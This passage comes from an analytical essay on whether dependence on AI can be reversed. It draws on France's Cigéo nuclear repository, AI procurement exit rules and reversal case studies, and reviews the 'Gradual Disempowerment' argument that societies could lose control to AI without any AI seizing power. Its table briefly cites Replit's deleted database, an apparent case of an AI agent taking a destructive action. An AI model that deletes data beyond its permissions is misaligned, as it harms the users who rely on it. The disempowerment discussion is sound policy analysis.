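| 1 | In a store, before disposal | Take it out, as the store's design intends | Run and guard the store |
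| 2 | In an open disposal cell underground | Reverse the steps that put it there | Manage and monitor the cells |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Prepare the site underground, then open the seal | Maintain the tunnels leading to the seal |
| 4 | In a sealed zone | Dig out the filled tunnels again | Keep detailed records and control the site |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Dig a new way in from the surface | Keep records and check the surroundings for as long as possible |
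| 6 | In the distant future, in a decaying container | Mine the waste | Nothing that safety depends on |

Each barrier adds to the work of retrieving the waste. At level 2, the machine that placed a package can pull it out. At level 4, workers must reopen the tunnels and then unseal the cell, and at level 5 they need a new shaft or ramp before they can do either. They would also need a new licence and somewhere to put the waste. The scale doesn't include prices, so it shows that retrieval costs more at level 5 than at level 4, but not how much more.

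An insurer could draw up a similar scale for its claims department as it loses its handlers and old tools. But the insurer can move from one level to the next without anyone deciding to, whereas someone at Cigéo has to decide to seal a tunnel.

### How the duty shapes Cigéo

The waste packages have to be sturdy and standardised, with room around them for a robot to grip. The cell walls must withstand the slow squeeze of the surrounding clay for more than 100 years, Amblard and Salmon explain in a report for the French parliament, *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (2026). Robots may have to clean rust off the packages before moving them. Engineers pulled a package out of a model cell in a French trial in 2008.

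Approval also comes in stages. A government decree would allow construction, and the first radioactive packages would go underground around 2050 in a pilot phase. Andra could go beyond that phase only if parliament passed a new law, and closing the repository permanently would require another. The most radioactive waste would not arrive until about 2080. At least every five years, Andra must review how it is keeping the project reversible.

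The project can't expand after the pilot phase unless parliament acts, but it continues even if nobody reads the five-yearly reviews. The parliamentary checkpoint comes late, however. The 2016 law that defined reversibility removed an earlier requirement for a parliamentary vote before the first licence. Révolution Énergétique's *Déchets nucléaires* puts the initial construction at €9.74 billion of a total of €33.36 billion, so about 29% of the money would be spent before parliament had to vote. Finishing would then look cheap compared with starting again elsewhere. Amblard and Salmon sensibly suggest an extra evaluation around 2040.

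A public inquiry from May to July this year drew 3,166 contributions, almost evenly split, and the commission running it gave a favourable opinion in September. According to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*, the commission attached two reservations, asking that Andra's reviews go to parliament every five years and that the pilot phase stop at 6,000 packages. The cap limits how much waste anyone would have to retrieve if the pilot went badly. The licensing decree could follow in 2027 or 2028.

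It is hard to say how much reversibility adds to the cost, because stronger packages and cell walls also make the repository safer to operate. The total has risen from the €25 billion target that the energy minister set in 2016, mostly because of inflation. Prices rose by 20% to 30% between the two estimates, which alone would bring the 2016 figure to between €30 billion and €32.5 billion. Andra had originally wanted €34.5 billion, according to the Assemblée nationale.

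The companies and public bodies that produce the waste pay for the repository, and they must set aside dedicated assets to cover their share. The safety authority, ASNR, warned in *Avis n° 2025-AV-012* (2025) that too low an estimate could leave the project short of funds. But Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) reports that the €33.36 billion doesn't cover retrieving the packages. According to the NEA, programmes normally pay to remove the occasional faulty package and leave a later generation to fund anything larger. There is a case for this, since a retrieval fund might sit unused for a century. Still, France has paid to make retrieval possible while leaving the cost of carrying it out to people who had no say in the decision.

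### Can a repository stay open too long?

A closed repository needs nobody to look after it. While it is open, people have to ventilate, monitor and repair it, and moving packages exposes workers to radiation and risks accidents. France has about 70,000 packages of waste set in bitumen, which can burn. Andra argues that a fire couldn't spread after closure because there would be no oxygen, so this danger exists mostly while the waste is easiest to retrieve. A war or an economic collapse could also leave the repository open and abandoned, which Andra has agreed to study. In *Retrievability considerations for geological disposal*, Britain's advisory committee on radioactive waste (CoRWM) explains why it prefers to move to disposal as soon as practicable.

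Other critics think the promise of retrieval is empty. Bure en Retz's *Extrait rapport commission sûreté nucléaire* reproduces part of a parliamentary inquiry that thought reversal possible only in the first few decades. Andra's director told the inquiry that retrieving the waste after 70 years of operation would take about another 70 years. Retrieval that slow might be acceptable if France had found a better use for the waste, but it would be useless in an emergency. Soulier Avocats' *Conformité du stockage des déchets radioactifs à la Constitution* explains that opponents also went to court because the law doesn't guarantee reversibility beyond 100 years. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in 2023.

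The safety objection seems the stronger of the two, and it also applies to AI. Doctors who practise without AI to preserve their skill may miss growths that it would have found. An organisation should therefore keep a fallback only while what it might still learn justifies that kind of harm, and it should state in advance what evidence would lead it to drop the fallback.

### Rules closer to AI

The EU Taxonomy is a 2020 regulation that defines which investments companies may describe as environmentally sustainable. It accepts some carbon-emitting activities that have no practical low-carbon alternative, but only if they don't lock in carbon-intensive assets over those assets' economic lifetime. For example, new gas power plants can qualify by one route only if they switch entirely to renewable or low-carbon gases by the end of 2035, under a plan that the company's management has approved.

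Data centres also fall in this transitional category. But the detailed criteria for them concern energy efficiency and refrigerants, so a data centre could qualify even if every hospital in the region could no longer operate without it. The Taxonomy also doesn't prohibit any investment, so a company that doesn't need the label can build a data centre without meeting the criteria.

The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, recommends real options analysis when uncertainty is large and officials will learn more later. This method counts the ability to change a plan as one of the plan's benefits, using the same calculation as quasi-option value. The usual example is a flood wall with foundations wide enough to carry a higher wall later. It costs more now, but the government can wait to see how far the sea rises before paying for the extra height.

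An official could use the same method to compare replacing an old system with AI and running the two side by side. In practice, the timing makes this harder. Large British projects go through three rounds of business case, the last just before the government signs the main contract. Most dependence on AI develops later, as staff leave.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against lock-in to AI suppliers by including contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere, passing on knowledge, licensing and clear pricing. The memo excluded national security systems, so it would not have covered the Pentagon's classified use of Claude. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to add a term to language model contracts that requires the supplier to pay for decommissioning its model if the supplier breaks the government's new rules on political neutrality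 and accuracy and doesn't fix the problem. That December the budget office issued instructions for applying the order.

This rule is unusual in specifying who pays for leaving. But the supplier pays only if it is at fault, so an agency that leaves for any other reason gets nothing. Both sets of rules also help an agency switch suppliers, but neither requires the agency to keep people who can do the work.

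### Authority, expertise and money

The right to stop using an AI system is useful only if someone can exercise it. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) imagines two hospitals that have bought AI systems. In the first, a committee can order the hospital to stop using its system, but there is no safe way to carry on without it. The second could change systems easily, but nobody there has to respond when staff report a serious problem. Both hospitals are stuck, and a better contract would not help either of them.

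Tran's review is conceptual and the hospitals are invented, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurs. It is more useful for ranking evidence that an organisation can leave a system. A successful trial of moving to another system, a funded continuity plan and staff who still have the skills are good evidence. A list of other suppliers or a right to end the contract is much weaker.

Cigéo does well on two of the three requirements but lacks the third, money. Parliament has the authority to stop the project from expanding, and Andra will have engineers on site who know how the packages went in. Many companies that use AI would probably have enough money to stop relying on it but too few people who know the work.

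### Putting exit into an AI business case

If an insurer's managers ask for £10 million to have a model handle claims, their business case should include an exit plan that sets out what the insurer would have to rebuild, who would do it, how long it would take and what it would cost. The managers will have to update these estimates during the project, because going back gets more expensive as less of the old claims process remains. The board could therefore release the money in stages and decide at each stage which parts of the old process the managers may dismantle.

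| Stage | Money released | What the insurer may give up | Cost of going back | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen claims only | £1 million | Nothing | £0.2 million | Handlers recheck a sample and find no more errors than before |
| All simple claims | £4 million | Half the handlers' posts | £2 million | The remaining handlers work for six weeks without AI |
| All claims | £5 million | The old case system | £6 million | None, but the board reassesses on a fixed date |

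The plan also needs a reserve for the fallback. If the insurer has to go back, it will need the whole £6 million. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of this and sets aside only the expected cost, £600,000, it will not have enough. Ten insurers could each pay £600,000 into a shared fund, which would cover one of them, but the fund would fail if a government withdrew the model that all ten were using.

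Holding the full reserve costs the insurer only the extra return it could have earned elsewhere, which is £300,000 a year if the money earns 3% on deposit instead of 8% in the business. If the project's returns can't cover this cost, the project was only worthwhile on the assumption that nobody would ever need to reverse it. Even with the money available, handlers take time to train, so the insurer should spend some of the reserve each year on keeping a few in practice. The project's managers shouldn't control the reserve, because they would be tempted to use it when the project runs over budget. The American warhead agency similarly moved money from its Fogbank pilot plant to other work.

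Finally, the reassessment date should fall while the insurer can still act on the results. If the supplier's contract renews automatically in January 2032 unless the insurer gives a year's notice, the board has to decide by the end of 2030, so the insurer should start its six-week test that summer. A review in late 2031 would come after the insurer had committed to another term.

### Who would pay

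The cost of leaving an AI supplier would fall on taxpayers in a public body and at first on the owners in a private firm, who would then pass on what they could to the firm's customers. A supplier could agree to cover part of the cost, but it would raise its price to match, and it benefits when its own customers find it hard to leave.

Few firms are likely to do all this voluntarily. The manager who proposes the project has to justify the reserve now, while the benefit may go to a successor ten years later. A rival that sets nothing aside can charge less. If the insurer can't reverse its decision, customers whose claims go unpaid bear some of the loss, so the insurer has less reason to prepare than it should.

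French nuclear operators build up their funds because the law makes them. The case for a rule is stronger there, since the waste already exists and somebody will certainly have to deal with it, whereas an insurer may never need to leave AI. Making every company hold reserves against every AI tool would waste a great deal of money. If a design studio can't work without its image generator, the loss is mostly its own. There is a good case for compulsion where an interruption would hurt other people who can't easily go elsewhere, as with hospitals, benefits offices and large insurers. Finance ministries could impose the rule on public bodies by withholding the second stage of funding until they comply, and financial regulators could require companies' existing exit plans to cover a return to human work.

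## Is dependence on AI unusually easy to reverse?

A rule that makes hospitals and insurers pay for a way to stop relying on AI is worth its cost only if stopping would otherwise be hard. The table compares the cases, ordered roughly by how long each reversal took.

| Case | Cost of going back | Time | Residue | Fallback | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Unknown, probably small | About a day | None known | An earlier copy | The customer, once he knew he could |
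| Suspension of Fable 5 | Unknown | 19 days until the model returned | A stricter filter and limits on use | Older and rival models | The US government |
| Commonwealth Bank's job cuts | Unknown | Weeks | Distress among staff | About 2,400 contact-centre staff | The bank, under union pressure |
| Norwegian doctors' use of AI | Unknown | No clear loss after about four months | None clear | Doctors who had worked without AI | The researchers and hospitals |
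| The Pentagon's removal of Claude | Unknown | 220 days | Staff lost agents they had built | Rival models, not yet in daily use on classified systems | The department's leaders |
| Klarna's customer service | Unknown | About 15 months until a small pilot | Unknown | Several thousand outsourced advisers | Klarna |
| Ford's design checks | Unknown | Three years of hiring | Cars from the old process still on the road | Veterans inside and outside the company | Ford |
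| Fogbank | At least $69 million | About eight years | A warhead programme a year late | A pilot plant and few records | The US warhead agency |
| Robodebt | About A$751 million in refunds and up to A$660.5 million for settlements | About a year for most refunds, into 2028 for other payments | Deaths and illness | Payment records | The Australian government |
| Loran in Britain | About £70 million announced | Funding came ten years after closure | Ships without receivers | The design and some stations | Britain, with its neighbours |
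| Celestial navigation in the US Navy | Little | Unknown; teaching resumed within about 20 years | Less practised officers | Merchant officers and books | The Navy |
| Meta's Hyperion data centre | Unknown | Not attempted | Gas plants that could outlast the contract | Other users of the site and its power, if any | Meta and its partners |

The AI cases near the top look much easier to reverse than Fogbank or Loran, but none of them involved giving up AI after years of relying on it. Replit's customer corrected an output, the Pentagon switched suppliers, and Commonwealth Bank still had its staff. The Norwegian doctors did stop using AI, but the experienced ones may never have relied on it.

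The table is also missing most of the costs. The three cost figures it has come from governments, which had to explain themselves to auditors, courts or the public. Companies seldom have to publish what a reversal cost them, so the table can't show that it is cheap to stop using AI.

In the quick reversals, a substitute was still available, such as a copy of the data, a full contact centre or a rival's model. Having a substitute seems to matter more than whether the technology was AI. The Navy's case also fits, because merchant officers had kept up the skill the Navy dropped. But there are only twelve cases here, and they are included because somebody documented them.

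### Why leaving AI might be easy

Organisations that rent their models have little money tied up in them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm of 341 people, with figures based partly on pay data and AI prices. The firm spends $500,000 once to adapt a model to do the work of 256 analysts, then $8,000 a year per position to run it, compared with the $94,000 an analyst earns. If the firm gave up the model, its sunk cost would be the $500,000, about what it pays five analysts in a year.

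Models also take instructions in ordinary language. A firm that changes models can start by giving the new one the same written instructions, though the Pentagon's contractors found that much more needed rebuilding. The instructions could also help people take the work back, because a new claims handler, for example, can read them, but they will leave out whatever the model didn't need to be told.

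A customer can usually choose between several suppliers or use an open-weight model, which its developer publishes so that others can run it on their own computers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička describes the open-weight models of Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as close to the most advanced models (Jedlička, 2026). A supplier can't easily withdraw a copy that already runs on a customer's computers.

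Finally, most organisations adopted these models recently and still employ people who did the work before.

Cheap rental, plain-language instructions and rival suppliers mainly make it easier to switch AI models. Returning the work to people is much easier only because adoption is recent, and that advantage disappears as the people who used to do the work leave or forget how. An insurer could therefore find it harder each year to do without AI, even while finding it easier to switch models.

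### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a society's dependence on AI could become effectively irreversible, even if no AI system tries to seize power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three need human labour. A government that treats its citizens too badly risks losing its taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do their work, the government needs its citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

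Each step toward relying on AI creates pressure for the next. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that let AI decide. Employers stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, so they come to need AI more. Companies that profit from AI spend some of those profits influencing laws and public opinion.

A remedy in one area can also cause problems in another. Suppose the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now rely on the state for income, and the state no longer depends on them. If they want to change course, they might not have the power to force a change.

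The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which lost ability leads to the same outcome. In its account, people delegate more to AI because it works more efficiently than they do, and their own abilities then decline until they can no longer resist.

Kulveit and colleagues support the parts of their argument in very different ways.

| Claim | Support | Type of support |
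|---|---|---|
| Economies have depended on human work | Labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century | Evidence about the past |
| States that need their citizens less listen to them less | Research on "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue | Evidence from a comparison |
| Economic power can shape law and culture | The tobacco industry's decades of lobbying and advertising | A historical example |
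| AI could replace people in nearly all mental work | Economic theory and simulations | A forecast |
| People lose their influence and can't regain it | Descriptions of possible future economies, cultures and states | A scenario |

The evidence is strongest for the claims about the past. Labour's steady share of income shows that economies still needed people after a century of automation, which could equally reassure someone who expects AI to follow the same pattern. Rentier states give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need taxes, but they still need human soldiers and officials. None of the examples is a society that handed its work to machines and then failed to take it back.

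Kulveit and colleagues sketch a scenario in which the danger would be hard to see coming. Wages could rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do everything. Good wages would then be a poor sign that people still had bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

*Position* (Kim, Lee and colleagues), a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies similar reasoning to skills. It defines AI lock-in as relying on AI so much that people lose skills, cope less well on their own and become vulnerable when AI is unavailable or compromised. Kim and colleagues claim that this is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations, and use scenarios to explore how it could grow from one person's fading skills to the failure of national infrastructure.

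Scenarios can show how lock-in might happen, but they aren't evidence that it is happening. The studies of doctors and programmers are evidence, but they show at most that some people lost a particular skill or failed to learn one. They don't show that a whole country has become unable to run something like its power grid.

Gartner's *AI's Double-Edged Sword* predicts that half of enterprises will face "irreversible skill shortages" in at least two critical roles by 2030, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. It also says that senior jobs in software development, recruiting and law often take 12 to 18 months to fill, which is a serious problem for an employer but not an irreversible one.

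### Could people change course?

Jedlička's main objection is that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that speeds up disempowerment, not the feedback that would slow it. People who lose work or influence tend to organise, and he cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American writers' union that fought for rules on AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely.

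But resistance doesn't always lead to reversal. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect. He also imagines a powerful group of companies and workers who earn their living from AI and defend it against opponents.

His example from the railways is more encouraging. The United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single standard. People can evidently change long-lived equipment on a large scale under political pressure. But the railways changed gauge and kept running trains, which is more like switching AI suppliers than giving up AI.

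Differences between countries could make dependence on AI easier to reverse in a way that Jedlička doesn't discuss. If one country kept training doctors to work without AI, other countries could later learn from those doctors, as the US Navy could draw on merchant officers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would fall behind economically and come under pressure to give up this approach.

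*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, asks whether people could respond to problems as they emerge. They probably could if the harm was visible and the people affected still had some power. Kulveit and colleagues fear that both conditions would weaken together. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, largely agrees and knows of no good solution. Irreversible disempowerment is therefore a coherent possibility, but this debate gives little basis for estimating how likely it is.

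The same online reply questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since AI systems that reliably did what people wanted might decide better than selfish or narrow-minded humans. That would be a reason to keep relying on AI, but it wouldn't show that people could stop if they wanted to.

### Being able to go back and wanting to

Banerjee and Singh's model shows how a firm could stay with AI for good even if leaving cost nothing. The firm gives each task to whichever worker is cheaper after allowing for risk. It chooses AI if

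C′ + λR′ < C + λR

Here C′ and C are the yearly costs of the AI and the person, R′ and R are the costs of the risks each brings, and λ is the weight the firm gives to risk. In the invented firm, λ is 1.5.

| | Direct cost | Risk, multiplied by 1.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | $94,000 | 1.5 × $5,000 = $7,500 | $101,500 |
| AI | $10,950 | 1.5 × $20,000 = $30,000 | $40,950 |

AI is $60,550 a year cheaper, even though its risks count for four times as much. The firm would return to analysts only if AI's risk figure rose from $20,000 to more than about $60,400, or if something else changed by as much.

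Banerjee and Singh then derive a result they call the irreversibility of automation. If AI is already cheaper for a task, its cost never rises, and human costs and the rules stay the same, the firm never gives the task back to a person. The result assumes that switching costs are negligible, so the firm could return to people at any time but has no reason to. By the definition of reversibility used for the other cases, this decision is easy to reverse, despite the result's name. Banerjee and Singh add that the irreversibility isn't absolute, since new regulations or greater AI risks could change the comparison.

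Adding a switching cost helps separate the two obstacles. Suppose the firm would have to spend $50,000 to recruit and train each analyst, which at 10% interest is $5,000 a year. If it expected conditions to stay the same afterwards, it would return to analysts once AI's yearly cost had risen by more than $65,550. Of that, $60,550 is AI's current yearly saving and only $5,000 is the cost of switching back. Cheaper rehiring would therefore hardly affect the firm's choice, though it would matter a great deal if a government withdrew the model.

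The assumption that AI's cost never rises is least likely to hold for the firms that depend most on AI, because a supplier can charge more when it knows its customers have no analysts left. Analysts may also become more expensive, since fewer people will know the work if most firms stop teaching it. A firm could then want analysts again just when they have become hard to find.

A manager can test which obstacle applies by asking whether the firm would return the work to people if somebody else paid for the switch. If so, the firm is staying with AI because of the cost of switching back. Otherwise, it prefers AI, and the manager still has to find out whether it could switch back in an emergency.

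### Five questions for classifying a decision

An organisation can turn the five measures of reversibility into questions. It should first decide whether it is asking about switching supplier or ending its reliance on AI, because the answers will differ.

| Question | Easy | Costly | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would it cost to go back from today, leaving out sunk costs? | Less than a year's savings from the decision | One to five years' savings | More, or money can't buy what is missing |
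| How long until the work is back to its former standard? | Less than the maximum tolerable period of disruption | Longer, but something else can do the work meanwhile | Longer, with nothing to do all of the work meanwhile |
| What would stay changed? | Nothing beyond ordinary complaints | Losses that money can make good | Serious losses that money can't make good |
| What could do the work today if the arrangement ended? | A fallback that passed a full test in the past year | A partial or untested fallback | Nothing |
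| Who can order the reversal? | The people it would protect, or someone who must act for them | Someone with no duty to act | Nobody can do it alone |

The limits of one and five years are arbitrary, and an organisation should choose its own. If it has no evidence for an answer, it should record "hard" until someone finds out. This is the opposite of Canada's rule for its assessment form, which gives unknown answers the lowest score.

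The hardest answer should determine how much scrutiny the decision gets. Averaging the answers would let four easy ones hide an injury that no payment could compensate for. If any answer is hard, someone senior should look at the evidence before the organisation goes ahead, but a hard answer alone is not a reason to refuse.

An insurer might try a chatbot on one enquiry in twenty for three months and keep all its staff. Another might stop hiring trainees for three years for a job that takes eight years to learn. The owner of a data centre might promise to pay at least $100 million a year for electricity for 20 years.

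| | Chatbot pilot | Halt to junior hiring | 20-year power contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Easy: end a subscription | Costly: train extra people and bid for rivals' experts | Hard: up to $2 billion in minimum payments |
| Time | Easy: a day | Hard: eight years, with too few experts to cover the gap | Costly: up to 20 years, though the site can keep running |
| Residue | Easy: a few wrong answers to correct | Costly: a shortage of at least 90 expert-years | Costly: power plants that other customers may have to pay for |
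| Fallback | Easy: staff who still handle the other 95% | Easy: 200 working experts | Hard until someone finds another buyer for the power |
| Who can reverse | Easy: a manager, and customers can ask for a person | Costly: the insurer, which has no duty to resume hiring | Costly: the owner, at a price; households can't |

The insurer's chatbot pilot needs little scrutiny as long as the staff stay. It should get a new rating the first time the insurer leaves a post unfilled because the chatbot is handling the work.

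For years, an assessor who asked only whether people could still do the work would approve the halt to hiring, because the number of experts doesn't start to fall until 2035. Asking the question about time would reveal the problem while the insurer can still hire trainees.

The power contract gets easier to leave as it nears its end. After 19 years, the remaining minimum payments are only $100 million. A right to resell the electricity also reduces the loss. If the owner has that right and finds a buyer at 60% of the contract price, it loses $40 million a year, or $800 million over the full 20 years. The owner can negotiate for that right before signing but may not get it afterwards.

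### Objections to the procedure

Two assessors may give different answers, as Waghmare and Sufi found when they classified software tools. If two people agreed on each question four times out of five, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all five answers only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). They would probably agree more often than that on the hardest answer, which sets the level of scrutiny. It would help if they worked separately, attached their evidence and wrote down the assumption behind any disagreement. The procedure is untested, so how well this would work is unknown.

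A rating can also become outdated quickly. If staff left the benefits office in the earlier example at a steady rate, the number of trained people would fall to the limit of 40 after about eleven months, so a yearly review would come just too late. A monthly staff count would catch the decline. Other changes, such as a supplier's new terms, can't be tracked with a simple number, so the rating needs an expiry date as well.

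A harder problem is that many reversible decisions can add up to an irreversible one. Suppose each of 100 insurers would need 95 more handlers to do without AI, and 2,000 experienced handlers in the country would be willing to move. Any one insurer could find its 95 and go back within months. But if a government withdrew the model they all used, together they would need 9,500 handlers at once.

Assessors could ask how the answers would change if every competitor went back in the same month. A regulator would still have to collect the answers and add them up, because no insurer knows its rivals' plans. For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and of major company decisions, and how complex laws become. They don't know at what level any of these would become dangerous, and list this as a research question. The five questions can't solve this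 problem, since an organisation that passes them all may still be helping to create it.

The last objection is that caution can also cause permanent losses. A hospital that does 1,000 colonoscopies a year might delay using AI for a year to protect its doctors' skills. Going by the trials that Budzyń's team cited, about 81 patients might then go home with growths that AI would have helped to find. Some of those growths could become cancer before the next examination.

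An assessor should therefore ask the same questions about waiting as about going ahead. If the hospital waits until next year to switch the tool on, it can't go back and examine this year's patients sooner. It could instead use the tool now and test its doctors' unaided skill on recorded examinations.
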